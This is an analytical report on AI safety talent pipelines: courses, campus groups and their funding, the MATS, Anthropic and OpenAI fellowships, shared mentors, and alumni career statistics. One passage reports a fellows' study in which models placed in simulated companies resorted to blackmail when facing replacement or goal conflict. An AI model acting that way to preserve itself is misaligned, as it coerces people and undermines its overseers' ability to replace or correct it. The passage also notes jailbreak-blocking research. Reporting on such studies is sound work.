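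The syllabus has moved towards methods that researchers can test on existing models. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* records that agent foundations had become an alternative to the governance week by early 2023. The course later dropped agent foundations. By then Erwan and others had founded BlueDot Impact to run the course. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) announced a new session on making models resist deliberate misuse, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do. Some campuses have kept more of the older structure. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the MIT group's syllabus, still has separate sessions on badly specified goals and on goals that a system picks up by accident.

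BlueDot Impact now divides the material between two free online courses, each with discussion groups of about eight people. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours and covers how fast AI might advance, what could go well or badly, and what people could do about it. *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and covers training on human feedback, interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, and ways to supervise or contain powerful models.

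BlueDot aims the strategy course at people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan" for making it go well. On the page for the technical course, it lists the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the first destination for graduates. It calls the course part of "a talent pipeline" and introduces promising participants to hiring managers. These positions are consistent if, as many in the field think, the companies' plans will improve only when more safety researchers work there. But to a critic like Holly Elmore, BlueDot is sending people to work for the companies they are worried about.

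The shift towards methods that the companies' safety teams use may reflect the companies' influence. It might equally reflect the arrival of language models that researchers could experiment on, which hardly existed in this form when Ngo wrote the first syllabus. The published changes do not show which mattered more.

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation had 400 participants in 2022, trained 3,500 people in 2024, and had reached a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. It has raised $71 million and moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. The total counts everyone who took a course, and far fewer changed careers because of it. BlueDot Impact credits the course with moving about 20 of the 2022 participants into safety work.

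### The Washington Post's figures and Open Philanthropy's reply

The Post's July 2023 article gave three figures for the campus groups' funding. Open Philanthropy, whose staff had spoken to the reporter before publication, publicly responded to each figure.

The largest figure was the "nearly half a billion dollars" that the reporter said Open Philanthropy had put into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. Open Philanthropy accepted the sum as its total spending on AI over eight years, counting part of its wider spending on effective altruism and existential risk. It said that less than 5% had gone to activities for students, such as groups and courses. That is at most $25 million, or about $3 million a year. The reporter listed think tanks, YouTube channels and research among the things the money had paid for, but introduced the sum just after a sentence about recruiting "an army of elite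 college students", so a reader could easily think that students got most of it.

Open Philanthropy did not say whether the 5% included the doctoral fellowships, which had cost about $7.4 million (1.5% of the total) by 2022. Even if the fellowships were additional, students received a small part of the money. A small share of spending can still have a large effect, since dinner and a reading list cost far less than a research laboratory.

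The article gave a figure of $80,000 a year for undergraduate organisers. Open Philanthropy explained that this was a full-time rate for someone who took a year off to organise in an expensive city, and that most organisers got much less. Part-time organisers received a fraction of it. At the top rate, an undergraduate who worked ten hours a week, a quarter of full time, would have earned $20,000 in a year. Open Philanthropy's later accounts support this explanation. Its $6.8 million for organisers works out at less than $68,000 per place over the whole period from 2022 to 2024, even though some places had several organisers.

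For group expenses, the article gave a maximum of $100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy said that nearly all groups had much lower budgets, and published one from an American organiser as a typical example:

| Item | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

The $100,000 is the most a group could get and the $7,500 is what one group planned to spend, without any pay for its organisers, so neither figure is an average.

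Harvard's group was far from typical. Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 just to lease its office, about twenty times the sample budget. The money went to a local nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, so it was not part of the organiser fellowship that the Post and Open Philanthropy were arguing about. Later grants to the nonprofit were larger. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records $550,000 for outreach to Harvard students, and its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records $1,170,000 a year later for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was probably right about the ordinary club, but its sample budget is a poor guide to what a donor will spend at the universities it cares about most.

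### The groups in 2026

In 2023 there were groups on about 20 campuses. By autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos (2026) reports that the number of organisers has since passed 100 a semester. If the number of fellows per university has stayed about the same, they are at around 80 universities. The total number of groups is probably higher, because experienced organisers can get money from Kairos without joining the fellowship.

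Undergraduates can no longer count on being paid. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) set out the terms in July: any fellow can apply for money for their group's activities, from computing power to pizza, but only graduate students can apply for a stipend. When Kairos took over the funding in 2025, it offered each group $500 to start with and more once the organisers had drafted a budget. Its promise to fund groups at about the old level seems to have covered their expenses but not their organisers' wages. The $80,000 figure for undergraduate organisers' pay comes from a scheme that has closed.

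Student pay has fallen, but the effort as a whole has more money. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years. The grant also pays for workshops, support for new organisations and SPAR, a remote research programme, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of the old scheme for organisers. Kairos plans to use some of the money to start groups at more top universities and to fund regional organisers who each look after several groups.

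Kairos once worried that students would take too long to become useful if powerful AI arrived soon. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years, and it now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only the people it rates most highly, perhaps the top 30% in Pathfinder. The time is shorter partly because some students drop out of university to work on AI safety. This may suit a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years, but a student who leaves without a degree bears much of the risk if the forecast is wrong.

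More students now come to AI safety without passing through effective altruism. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the Hugging Face break-in. Kairos found that more of the applications were weak, although the number of strong ones had also grown. Students can also take university courses on AI safety without joining a club. Barak taught one to graduate students at Harvard that required a knowledge of proofs, probability and machine learning (Barak, 2025).

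Effective altruism is still present in the campus groups. The movement's own opportunities board lists the *Pathfinder Fellowship* as a way to become more involved in it. A student whose interest began with a news story about Hugging Face may therefore attend a reading group for months without knowing much about the movement or the donor behind it. It is unclear how many such students there are, because Kairos does not separate them in its application figures.

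### The Stanford Critical AI Group

Some students have organised around different worries. The Stanford Critical AI Group's manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?* (Critical AI, 2026), argues that funding from "AI labs, big tech, and effective altruist groups" has distorted public discussion of AI. The group's members believe this money directs attention to superintelligence and catastrophe and away from surveillance, military uses, the environmental cost of data centres, harm to children and the hidden labour behind AI systems.

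The manifesto does not name Coefficient Giving, Kairos or Stanford AI Alignment, or give any sums. It describes all three kinds of funder as having corporate conflicts of interest. Moskovitz, the largest effective altruist donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, which gives the charge some support in his case, but the manifesto doesn't mention this or offer any other evidence. It is good evidence that some students and academics distrust this money, but not that the money has changed what anyone studies.

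The group is partly a rival to Stanford AI Alignment, but its members direct much of their criticism at Silicon Valley and at Stanford's part in creating it. They accept that safety tests can be useful when the tests address the right social problems and meet binding regulations. Unlike PauseAI, they reject a ban or moratorium. They want governments to regulate AI sector by sector, as they do electricity or aviation.

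The group openly includes faculty, whereas Mukobi was at first wary of professors. Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, signed the manifesto, as did the communication scholar Angèle Christin and dozens of people from other universities. Its working groups study subjects that the 2021 version of AI Safety Fundamentals left out, such as companies' use of personal data to charge different customers different prices.

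## Mentored research fellowships, including those run by AI companies

A student who has finished a course and wants to do research can apply for a mentored fellowship. Donors fund some of these fellowships and AI companies fund others. The two kinds recruit similar people, and some supervisors work in both.

### MATS from application to job search

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest so far, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors a year earlier, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* and *Summer 2025*. Many fellows are no longer students. Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs MATS, said that the median fellow is 27, about a fifth have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a doctorate. He gave these figures in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors.

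MATS's latest application round was for the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027. Applicants gave their background, named two referees, answered some written questions and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who passed this stage and wanted to do empirical research (mostly experiments on existing models) then took one or two tests of research judgement and programming. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. Candidates next applied to "streams", sets of projects led by one or more mentors. Mentors interviewed candidates or set them work, then ranked them. MATS combined these rankings with the applicants' own and made offers in November.

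Few applicants get that far. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to be the programme's own, follows the summer 2026 round:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

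Competition has become a little stiffer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, counts 1,454 completed applications for the summer 2025 cohort, which is one place for every 15 applicants. In summer 2026 there was one offer for about every 17 applicants.

The largest cut in 2026 came before any mentor had seen the applications. MATS used a language model to grade applicants' materials, and for the empirical track it combined the grades into a score:

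score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the streams directly, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. Suppose a biologist and a specialist in language models both earn 8 out of 10 for research. The biologist's 8 becomes 4.8, which lowers her total by 1.6 points. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find people who can contribute within twelve weeks, but it favours those who already work on the mentors' topics. (MATS forbids applicants to use language models for their own written answers unless a test allows it.)

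The overview of the analysis (MATS, 2026) casts doubt on how well anyone can pick fellows from an application. A standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because mentors could rate only the people admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on it. Still, all the application data together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS probably turns away many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

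MATS fellows in the January cohort will get $19,200 for twelve weeks, along with free housing, food and travel. That is $6,400 a month, up from the $5,000 listed for the autumn in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The basic computing budget is $24,000, and fellows on technical tracks can have up to twice that. They have to justify what they spend. Kidd said early in 2026, when the budget was $12,000, that most people used far less. He also said that fellows are not employees and that their money comes as a grant from a third party, while MATS provides the housing, office and mentoring.

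MATS fellows normally meet their mentors for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a MATS research manager, who helps them plan and work through obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS reports more than 215 publications over four years.

After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. According to Kidd, about 75% of all fellows continue. A typical fellow therefore spends most of a year in the programme.

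MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. AI companies have an advantage in hiring former fellows because they generally pay more than nonprofits. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer at a frontier developer could expect around $350,000 a year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI had been paying its research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Some nonprofits, such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, pay much closer to the companies' rates.

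### SPAR, ERA and ARENA

Kidd advises people who want to get into MATS to try other programmes too, since mentors look for evidence that an applicant has already done some research. Three of the programmes he named require very different amounts of time.

SPAR is the easiest to combine with a degree because its projects are remote and part-time. They last about three months. Participants in its 2025 rounds received no stipend. Each mentor set the entry requirements, so some projects were open to people with little technical background. ERA runs a full-time fellowship in Cambridge, England. In 2025 it lasted about two months, paid its fellows, and took early-career applicants without requiring previous AI safety research. ARENA is a bootcamp of about five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI. It teaches the engineering behind safety experiments through set exercises and expects applicants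 to know Python and some university mathematics. In 2025 it covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipend.

A student who needs to earn money over the summer could therefore afford ERA or MATS more easily than ARENA. SPAR costs little per participant and can take many more people, but a student who gives it ten hours a week will get much less done than a MATS fellow working forty hours.

### Anthropic's fellowship

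Anthropic took applications for its first cohort of fellows until January 2025. It has since had more than 200 fellows, according to the programme's page. Kidd thought the programme accepted about 2% of applicants, which would make it harder to get into than MATS.

Anthropic's 2026 fellowship offers four months of full-time research at $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. A fellow in the United States earns about $67,000 in total. The weekly rate is 2.4 times that of MATS, though MATS also provides housing and meals. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, while MATS helps foreigners get US visas, so an Indian student without the right to work in any of the three countries can apply to MATS but not to Anthropic.

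Anthropic's researchers propose projects, which fellows choose from and help to shape. Fellows mainly use tools available to outsiders, such as openly released models and the paid public interfaces to commercial ones. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Another fellow developed a way to block a class of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which are meant to stop people from misusing its more capable models. The method made the models harder to misuse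 and also helped Anthropic to sell them.

Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. Anthropic said in its January 2026 job posting that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Both figures may be right, since people can turn offers down. In a later posting, Anthropic gave a range of 25% to 50% for offers. If the 35% applies to most of the 200 fellows, the programme has supplied Anthropic with about 70 staff.

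These figures come largely from the time when the programme was only for safety and security research. In March 2026 Anthropic still described its purpose as to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and wanted people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. By the time it was recruiting for a cohort due to start in late September, Anthropic described the aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". It now wanted people who were motivated by making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole". The programme had five streams:

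- AI safety;
- AI security;
- economics and societal impacts;
- reinforcement learning;
- machine-learning systems and performance.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. The tasks and the scoring together are called an environment. Anthropic offers these fellows projects on environments for safety-related tasks, and others on environments "to improve Claude models at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise". The second kind of project is capabilities work, because a chemist who builds a good set of chemistry problems makes the next Claude better at chemistry.

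The systems stream is harder to classify. Its possible projects include simulating how programs run on specialised AI chips, making open-source software work on more kinds of chip, and building infrastructure for other fellows' projects. Cheaper and faster computing helps anyone who runs experiments, including safety researchers. But Anthropic spends far more on training and running its products than its fellows spend on safety experiments, so the products would probably get most of the benefit of a general improvement.

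Anthropic acknowledges this difference, calling some of the projects "capabilities-focused". *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from the careers office at USC's Viterbi engineering school, urges students graduating in December to apply. It mentions an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing AI's potentially catastrophic consequences, then lists the safety, systems and reinforcement-learning streams together. A student who reads only the notice could easily take all of them for safety fellowships.

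### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's programme is newer and, at least on paper, concerned only with safety. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from the company, and can work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models).

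OpenAI's priority topics include ethics, safety testing, privacy protection, oversight of AI agents and prevention of severe misuse. The company invites social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. Its topics are somewhat broader than those in Anthropic's safety stream, and a student could work on privacy, which the standard introductory courses have mostly left out.

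Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's public interface but have no access to its internal systems. This restriction protects the company's secrets and limits the damage if a fellow's computer is hacked. Other researchers can also repeat experiments that use only public tools. But fellows cannot examine unreleased models or the training process. For example, when OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a fellow with only public access could not have checked how the model behaved in the company's tests.

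OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after the New Yorker published an investigation into the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI must have started planning the fellowship earlier, since it already had dates, an application form and an arrangement with Constellation, but it may have chosen the day with the article in mind. A fellowship for outsiders with no internal access cannot replace a team that worked inside the company on its unreleased models.

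### Shared mentors

MATS does not advertise what share of its mentors work for frontier developers, but its published lists give a rough minimum. MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for the company's stream, lists 11 mentors, all Anthropic staff. Kidd and MATS named at least five more in 2026 who worked at Google DeepMind. That makes at least 16, or about a sixth of a cohort with 100 mentors. The true share is probably higher, because people from OpenAI also supervise fellows and the Google DeepMind count is incomplete. Some mentors also take many more fellows than others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

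Nine of the eleven Anthropic mentors at MATS also appear as possible mentors in the company's January 2026 posting for its own fellowship. Two students could therefore work for the same researcher on similar projects, one funded by donors through MATS and the other by Anthropic.

These fellowships attract students because they can learn from people who work on the most advanced models and know which problems are still open. These mentors may also help them publish. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic stream usually end up as first or joint first author of a paper.

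The company gives up some staff time and gets research that its staff want done. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the benefits mentors most often reported were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and "advancing my particular projects". MATS still covers living costs and computing for fellows in the Anthropic stream, so donors are in effect paying for some research that a very rich company might otherwise have funded. How much this matters depends on the research. A published method for detecting deception in models can help every developer and independent tester, while a better filter for Claude mainly helps Anthropic and its users.

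It is harder to say how much this reduces independence. In the large joint stream that Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research ran in summer 2026, the primary mentor was the main decision-maker at key points in a project. A fellow who found a serious flaw in the safeguards of the mentor's employer would need the mentor's support to pursue it. The study of 16 models is some evidence that the mentors welcome bad news, since Anthropic's models were among those that resorted to blackmail, and the company promotes the result. But that result was about how models behave, and it included competitors' models. A finding that Anthropic had broken its own rules on releasing models would be a much harder test of whether mentors welcome bad news.

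The companies may also influence who becomes a mentor. MATS had 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and took about half of them. Kidd explained that a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers and heads of organisations rates the candidates, and that its ratings largely determine which topics MATS supports. MATS also reserves some places for variety because it suspects the committee is biased. A reader of *MATS mentor selection* who asked for the list of committee members was told that MATS kept it private to get more honest ratings, as journals do with anonymous reviewers. That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders cannot check how many of the members work for frontier developers.

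### Shared research topics

MATS and Anthropic's own safety fellowship offer nearly the same subjects. Anthropic's mentors at MATS oversee work on building deliberately misaligned models for study, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, making models resistant to attack, and limiting the harm an uncooperative model could do. Anthropic's fellows can also choose from all four.

The programmes also match people to projects in a similar way. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran a "Project Pitch Session" at the start of MATS, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed projects. Fellows in the joint stream had about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and were assigned to projects from the second week. They could also propose their own ideas, but a beginner with a week to decide will tend to choose something a senior researcher has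 already thought through, especially if that researcher will supervise her.

This arrangement saves the student from spending half of her fellowship on a question that proves hopeless. It gives the company more experiments on questions it cares about and a chance to explore ideas that its own staff are too busy to try. However, problems that interest no frontier developer may attract fewer fellows. MATS offers alternatives, such as mathematical work at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, and the study of agent foundations. In autumn 2026 it added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. But 107 of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 had chosen the empirical track, some of them alongside other tracks. Kidd estimated in the interview that only about a tenth of the programme was on governance.

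Employers also influence which skills MATS looks for. When it asked 31 laboratory heads and hiring managers in AI safety what kind of people they needed, they most often wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people with good judgement who can advance an existing line of research through experiments. Anthropic's mentors now ask for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". A training programme should find out what employers want, but capabilities teams also want people who can run experiments on language models quickly and well.

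### Constellation

Constellation connects the donors to Anthropic and OpenAI more directly than MATS does. It is among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. It is also Anthropic's "official recruiting partner" for the fellows programme, handling applications and interviews and running the Berkeley workspace. OpenAI's fellows can work in the same centre, and applicants send questions about that fellowship to a Constellation email address.

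Constellation also runs its own programme. *Astra Fellowship* describes three to six months in Berkeley with mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about $15,000 a month for computing, and help finding a job afterwards. A student might therefore deal with the same nonprofit whether she applied to Anthropic, OpenAI or a fellowship run by neither.

A newcomer in a shared office can ask the person at the next desk how to fix an experiment, and can hear about jobs before anyone advertises them. The companies get an experienced recruiter and an office full of people who already know the field. They may also gain some credibility, since a safety fellowship based at a nonprofit looks more independent than one at company headquarters.

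Neither company says in its postings whether it pays Constellation for these services. If the payments don't cover the costs, donors are subsidising recruitment for companies that could easily afford it. If they do, Constellation has two frontier developers as customers and a reason to avoid upsetting them. Constellation also houses organisations that need to be free to criticise those companies. Sharing a building lets company fellows hear objections they might not hear at work, and it doesn't prevent criticism, but it is awkward to publish a harsh assessment of people one sees regularly.

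Anthropic's new streams made this problem more serious. For the cohort due to start in September 2026, Constellation supported only the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supported those on capabilities projects. But everyone still applied through the same portal, and Anthropic said Constellation handled applications and interviews. A nonprofit funded by safety donors was therefore helping to recruit for capabilities work, even if only for a few places.

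Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications, and it seems to have done so. *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the January 2027 posting on the job board WFH.team, lists those two streams with their own application and a workspace in San Francisco, and does not mention Constellation. If the copy is accurate, the overlap lasted about one recruitment round.

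### References

MATS asks applicants for two referees but contacts them only for some late-stage candidates. Its analysis of past cohorts found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with selection. Such references were only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings, and other information in the application mostly accounted for that link. The analysis still recommends pointing them out to the mentors who review applications. This would help a student whose referee is a safety researcher they met at a campus retreat more than an equally good student whose referee is a statistics professor in Nairobi.

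MATS analysed a 2025 survey in which alumni could name what had helped them. Thirty-two credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the three answers about credentials and contacts together received more than twice as many mentions. About 120 people replied, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part.

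A good reference from an Anthropic researcher can substitute for a degree from a famous university or a doctorate, which opens the field to people who have neither. Anthropic learns far more about someone from twelve weeks of working together than from an interview, and it doesn't pay the stipend if she is a MATS fellow. The fellow has a strong reason to stay on good terms with her mentor, whose employer may be the best-paying in her field. This could make her reluctant to criticise the company during the fellowship, and perhaps for as long as she might need the reference.

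## What the programmes change and where participants end up working

To judge what a programme did for a participant, it helps to know what work she does now and what she would be doing if she hadn't taken part. Organisers and funders have published a fair amount about participants' current work, nearly all of it from voluntary surveys, but much less about what they would have done otherwise.

### What people in the field credit

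Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed people in the field in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to find out whether its own grants had worked. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal gives results from the second survey, which covered 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompts, the four things that had most influenced their career path, and some gave personal answers such as "my partner".

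Of those surveyed, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Some of the individual answers were:

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

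Campus clubs, which cost the funder little, ranked highest. The low figure for MATS is a poor guide to the programme today, because MATS had only started in the winter of 2021–22 and Bergal warns that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and people who run student programmes for a living are more likely than most to have started in one. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought Coefficient's grantees to mind. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages appear to be uncorrected.

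A bigger problem is that the survey covered only people who already work on catastrophic risks or seem likely to. It would mostly miss anyone who joined a campus group and then lost interest, disliked the members, or went off to build more powerful models. Even if groups did bring in all 82 people who named them, they might also have put off 20 other able students or 500, and the survey result would be 25% in both cases.

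For the same reason, the survey can't show how often a programme works. Bergal concludes that some easily run programmes "reliably influence" careers, but her team only asked people in the field how they had got there. Testing her conclusion would require finding out what all of a programme's participants went on to do, for example the 130 or so students who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT reading groups in autumn 2022.

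A place in someone's top four can also reflect very different amounts of influence. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on safety internships instead. He credits, among other influences, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours that put him in touch with safety researchers. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, guessed that the people around her at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. If both had named a university group, each would have added one to the same total, although a new career counts for far more in the multiplier argument than a six-month head start.

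### MATS's survey of 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 35 (49%) were working or interning on alignment or on control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do). Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

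MATS combines the first two groups to say that 78% stayed in safety work, but independent research is often a stage between jobs. One respondent called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found living on short-term grants too stressful. Some of the 21 independent researchers have presumably taken jobs since the survey, so it doesn't show where they ended up working.

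MATS also asked what difference the programme had made. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or after it, though the most common kind was a LessWrong post. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those two answers should be counted separately, because someone who thinks there was a one-in-four chance that MATS made the difference could choose "possibly".

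The evidence on jobs has a similar weakness. Just over half of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS. Only 8% of alumni said the programme had not helped them do so, and the rest mostly credited better skills or a stronger record to show employers. That is believable, but people are poor judges of how they would have done in an interview without a qualification they had.

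A few people reported harm. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another felt out of place in the field afterwards and became less involved. A survey like this probably misses many such people, because those who left disappointed have little reason to fill it in.

### The alumni who did not reply

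If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and about 85 did not answer. The share of all alumni in capabilities work depends heavily on what those 85 were doing. The figures below are illustrations, and none of them is an estimate:

| Assumed share of non-respondents in capabilities work | Resulting share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 14% |
| All | 55% |

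The last row is not credible, but the survey alone can't rule it out. The 10% row is quite possible, and would mean that eight or nine of the alumni who didn't respond worked on capabilities, in addition to the one who reported doing so.

A percentage based on one person is also very imprecise, even without any bias in who replied. If eight of the 157 alumni had been in capabilities work, a random sample of 72 would still have included at most one of them about one time in twenty.

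The published figure has already changed for this reason. MATS first reported 7%, based on five people who had ticked the capabilities box. Two of them had not finished the programme by the report's cut-off date. Another two had replied in September 2024, too late for the data MATS used, which left one. Adding the late pair back would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS calls that figure misrepresentative because it would include the two late replies from people in capabilities work but leave out those from several other eligible alumni.

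MATS is right about that, but the late replies still matter. Survey researchers often treat people who answer late as a rough guide to those who never answer, and at least two of the late replies came from people in capabilities work. MATS doesn't give the total number of late replies, so readers can't work out a rate to compare with the 1.4%.

### Eight safety roles for each capabilities role

MATS now says that its longitudinal career data, which follow the same people over time, show eight alumni employed in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. In the 2024 survey, the ratio was higher, at 35 to 1 among people with jobs, or 56 to 1 with independent researchers included.

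The new ratio came without a headcount, a date or a definition of either kind of role. In 2024 MATS told a reader that the survey was incomplete, so it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. The ratio may come from that project, in which case it doesn't depend on which alumni chose to reply. MATS also has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of its alumni in capabilities work. So the 8 to 1 ratio is probably nearer the truth than the 1.4%, though outsiders can't check it.

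If the safety roles in the ratio are the ones that employ 75% of alumni by MATS's count, then a little over 9% of alumni are in capabilities roles and about 16% do something else. The Cognitive Revolution put the number of alumni at 446 early in 2026, so about 42 of them would be working on capabilities. This is only a rough illustration, because MATS may have counted different people for the ratio and the 75% figure.

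It isn't clear why the two ratios are so far apart. Non-response could explain the whole gap. If 60% of the 85 alumni who didn't respond in 2024 were in safety work and 15% were in capabilities work, the ratio for the first four cohorts would already have been about 8 to 1. Later cohorts may also have gone to AI companies more often, some people may have changed jobs, or MATS may have started to count certain jobs differently. Each explanation would mean something different for a donor. For example, if alumni move into capabilities work after a few years, even an accurate survey taken soon after a fellowship will overstate how many stay in safety work.

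### Which employers they join

The 2025 alumni survey is a possible source for how many alumni work for Anthropic or OpenAI. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 replies, from the fourth cohort onwards. Its results table gives the share of each cohort at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab". Across all the cohorts, those shares add up to about 101 of the 106 people at safety organisations and about 86 at frontier laboratories.

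Both figures can be right only if most people appear in both columns. In its commentary, MATS puts the share at safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, which doesn't match the table either. Either the data contain a coding error or the headings mean something unusual. In both cases, the table isn't reliable evidence that four-fifths of MATS fellows go to frontier developers. MATS treats the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

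For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI. He found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. In reply to a reader, he estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier developers but not on explicit safety teams.

Clay mentions no stake in any single programme's results, and his data did not depend on people replying. But he describes the findings as directional. He used AI tools to extract some of the data and had no formal definition of AI safety work, so he judged the jobs by eye. He also saw only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People still in the field have good reason to keep it on their profiles, but someone who went back to banking may have deleted it.

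The 80% may also include people who have not yet found a job. Clay's dataset covers current fellows as well as alumni, and 11% of the people in it, including 20% of ERA's fellows, did another fellowship after the one he was studying. A second fellowship does not show that the first one led to a career, though it may be a sensible way to spend another three months learning.

Clay's 30 people are also a different group from the capabilities workers in MATS's ratio. They would include a lawyer or policy adviser at OpenAI but not an engineer who trains models at a small start-up, so the two figures contradict each other less than they seem to.

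### BlueDot, ARENA and the missing comparison groups

BlueDot Impact provides the clearest example of the gap between how many participants work in AI safety and how many do so because of a course. According to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki article summarising BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 participants, 123 of 342 (36%) now work full-time on AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with only 20 of those careers.

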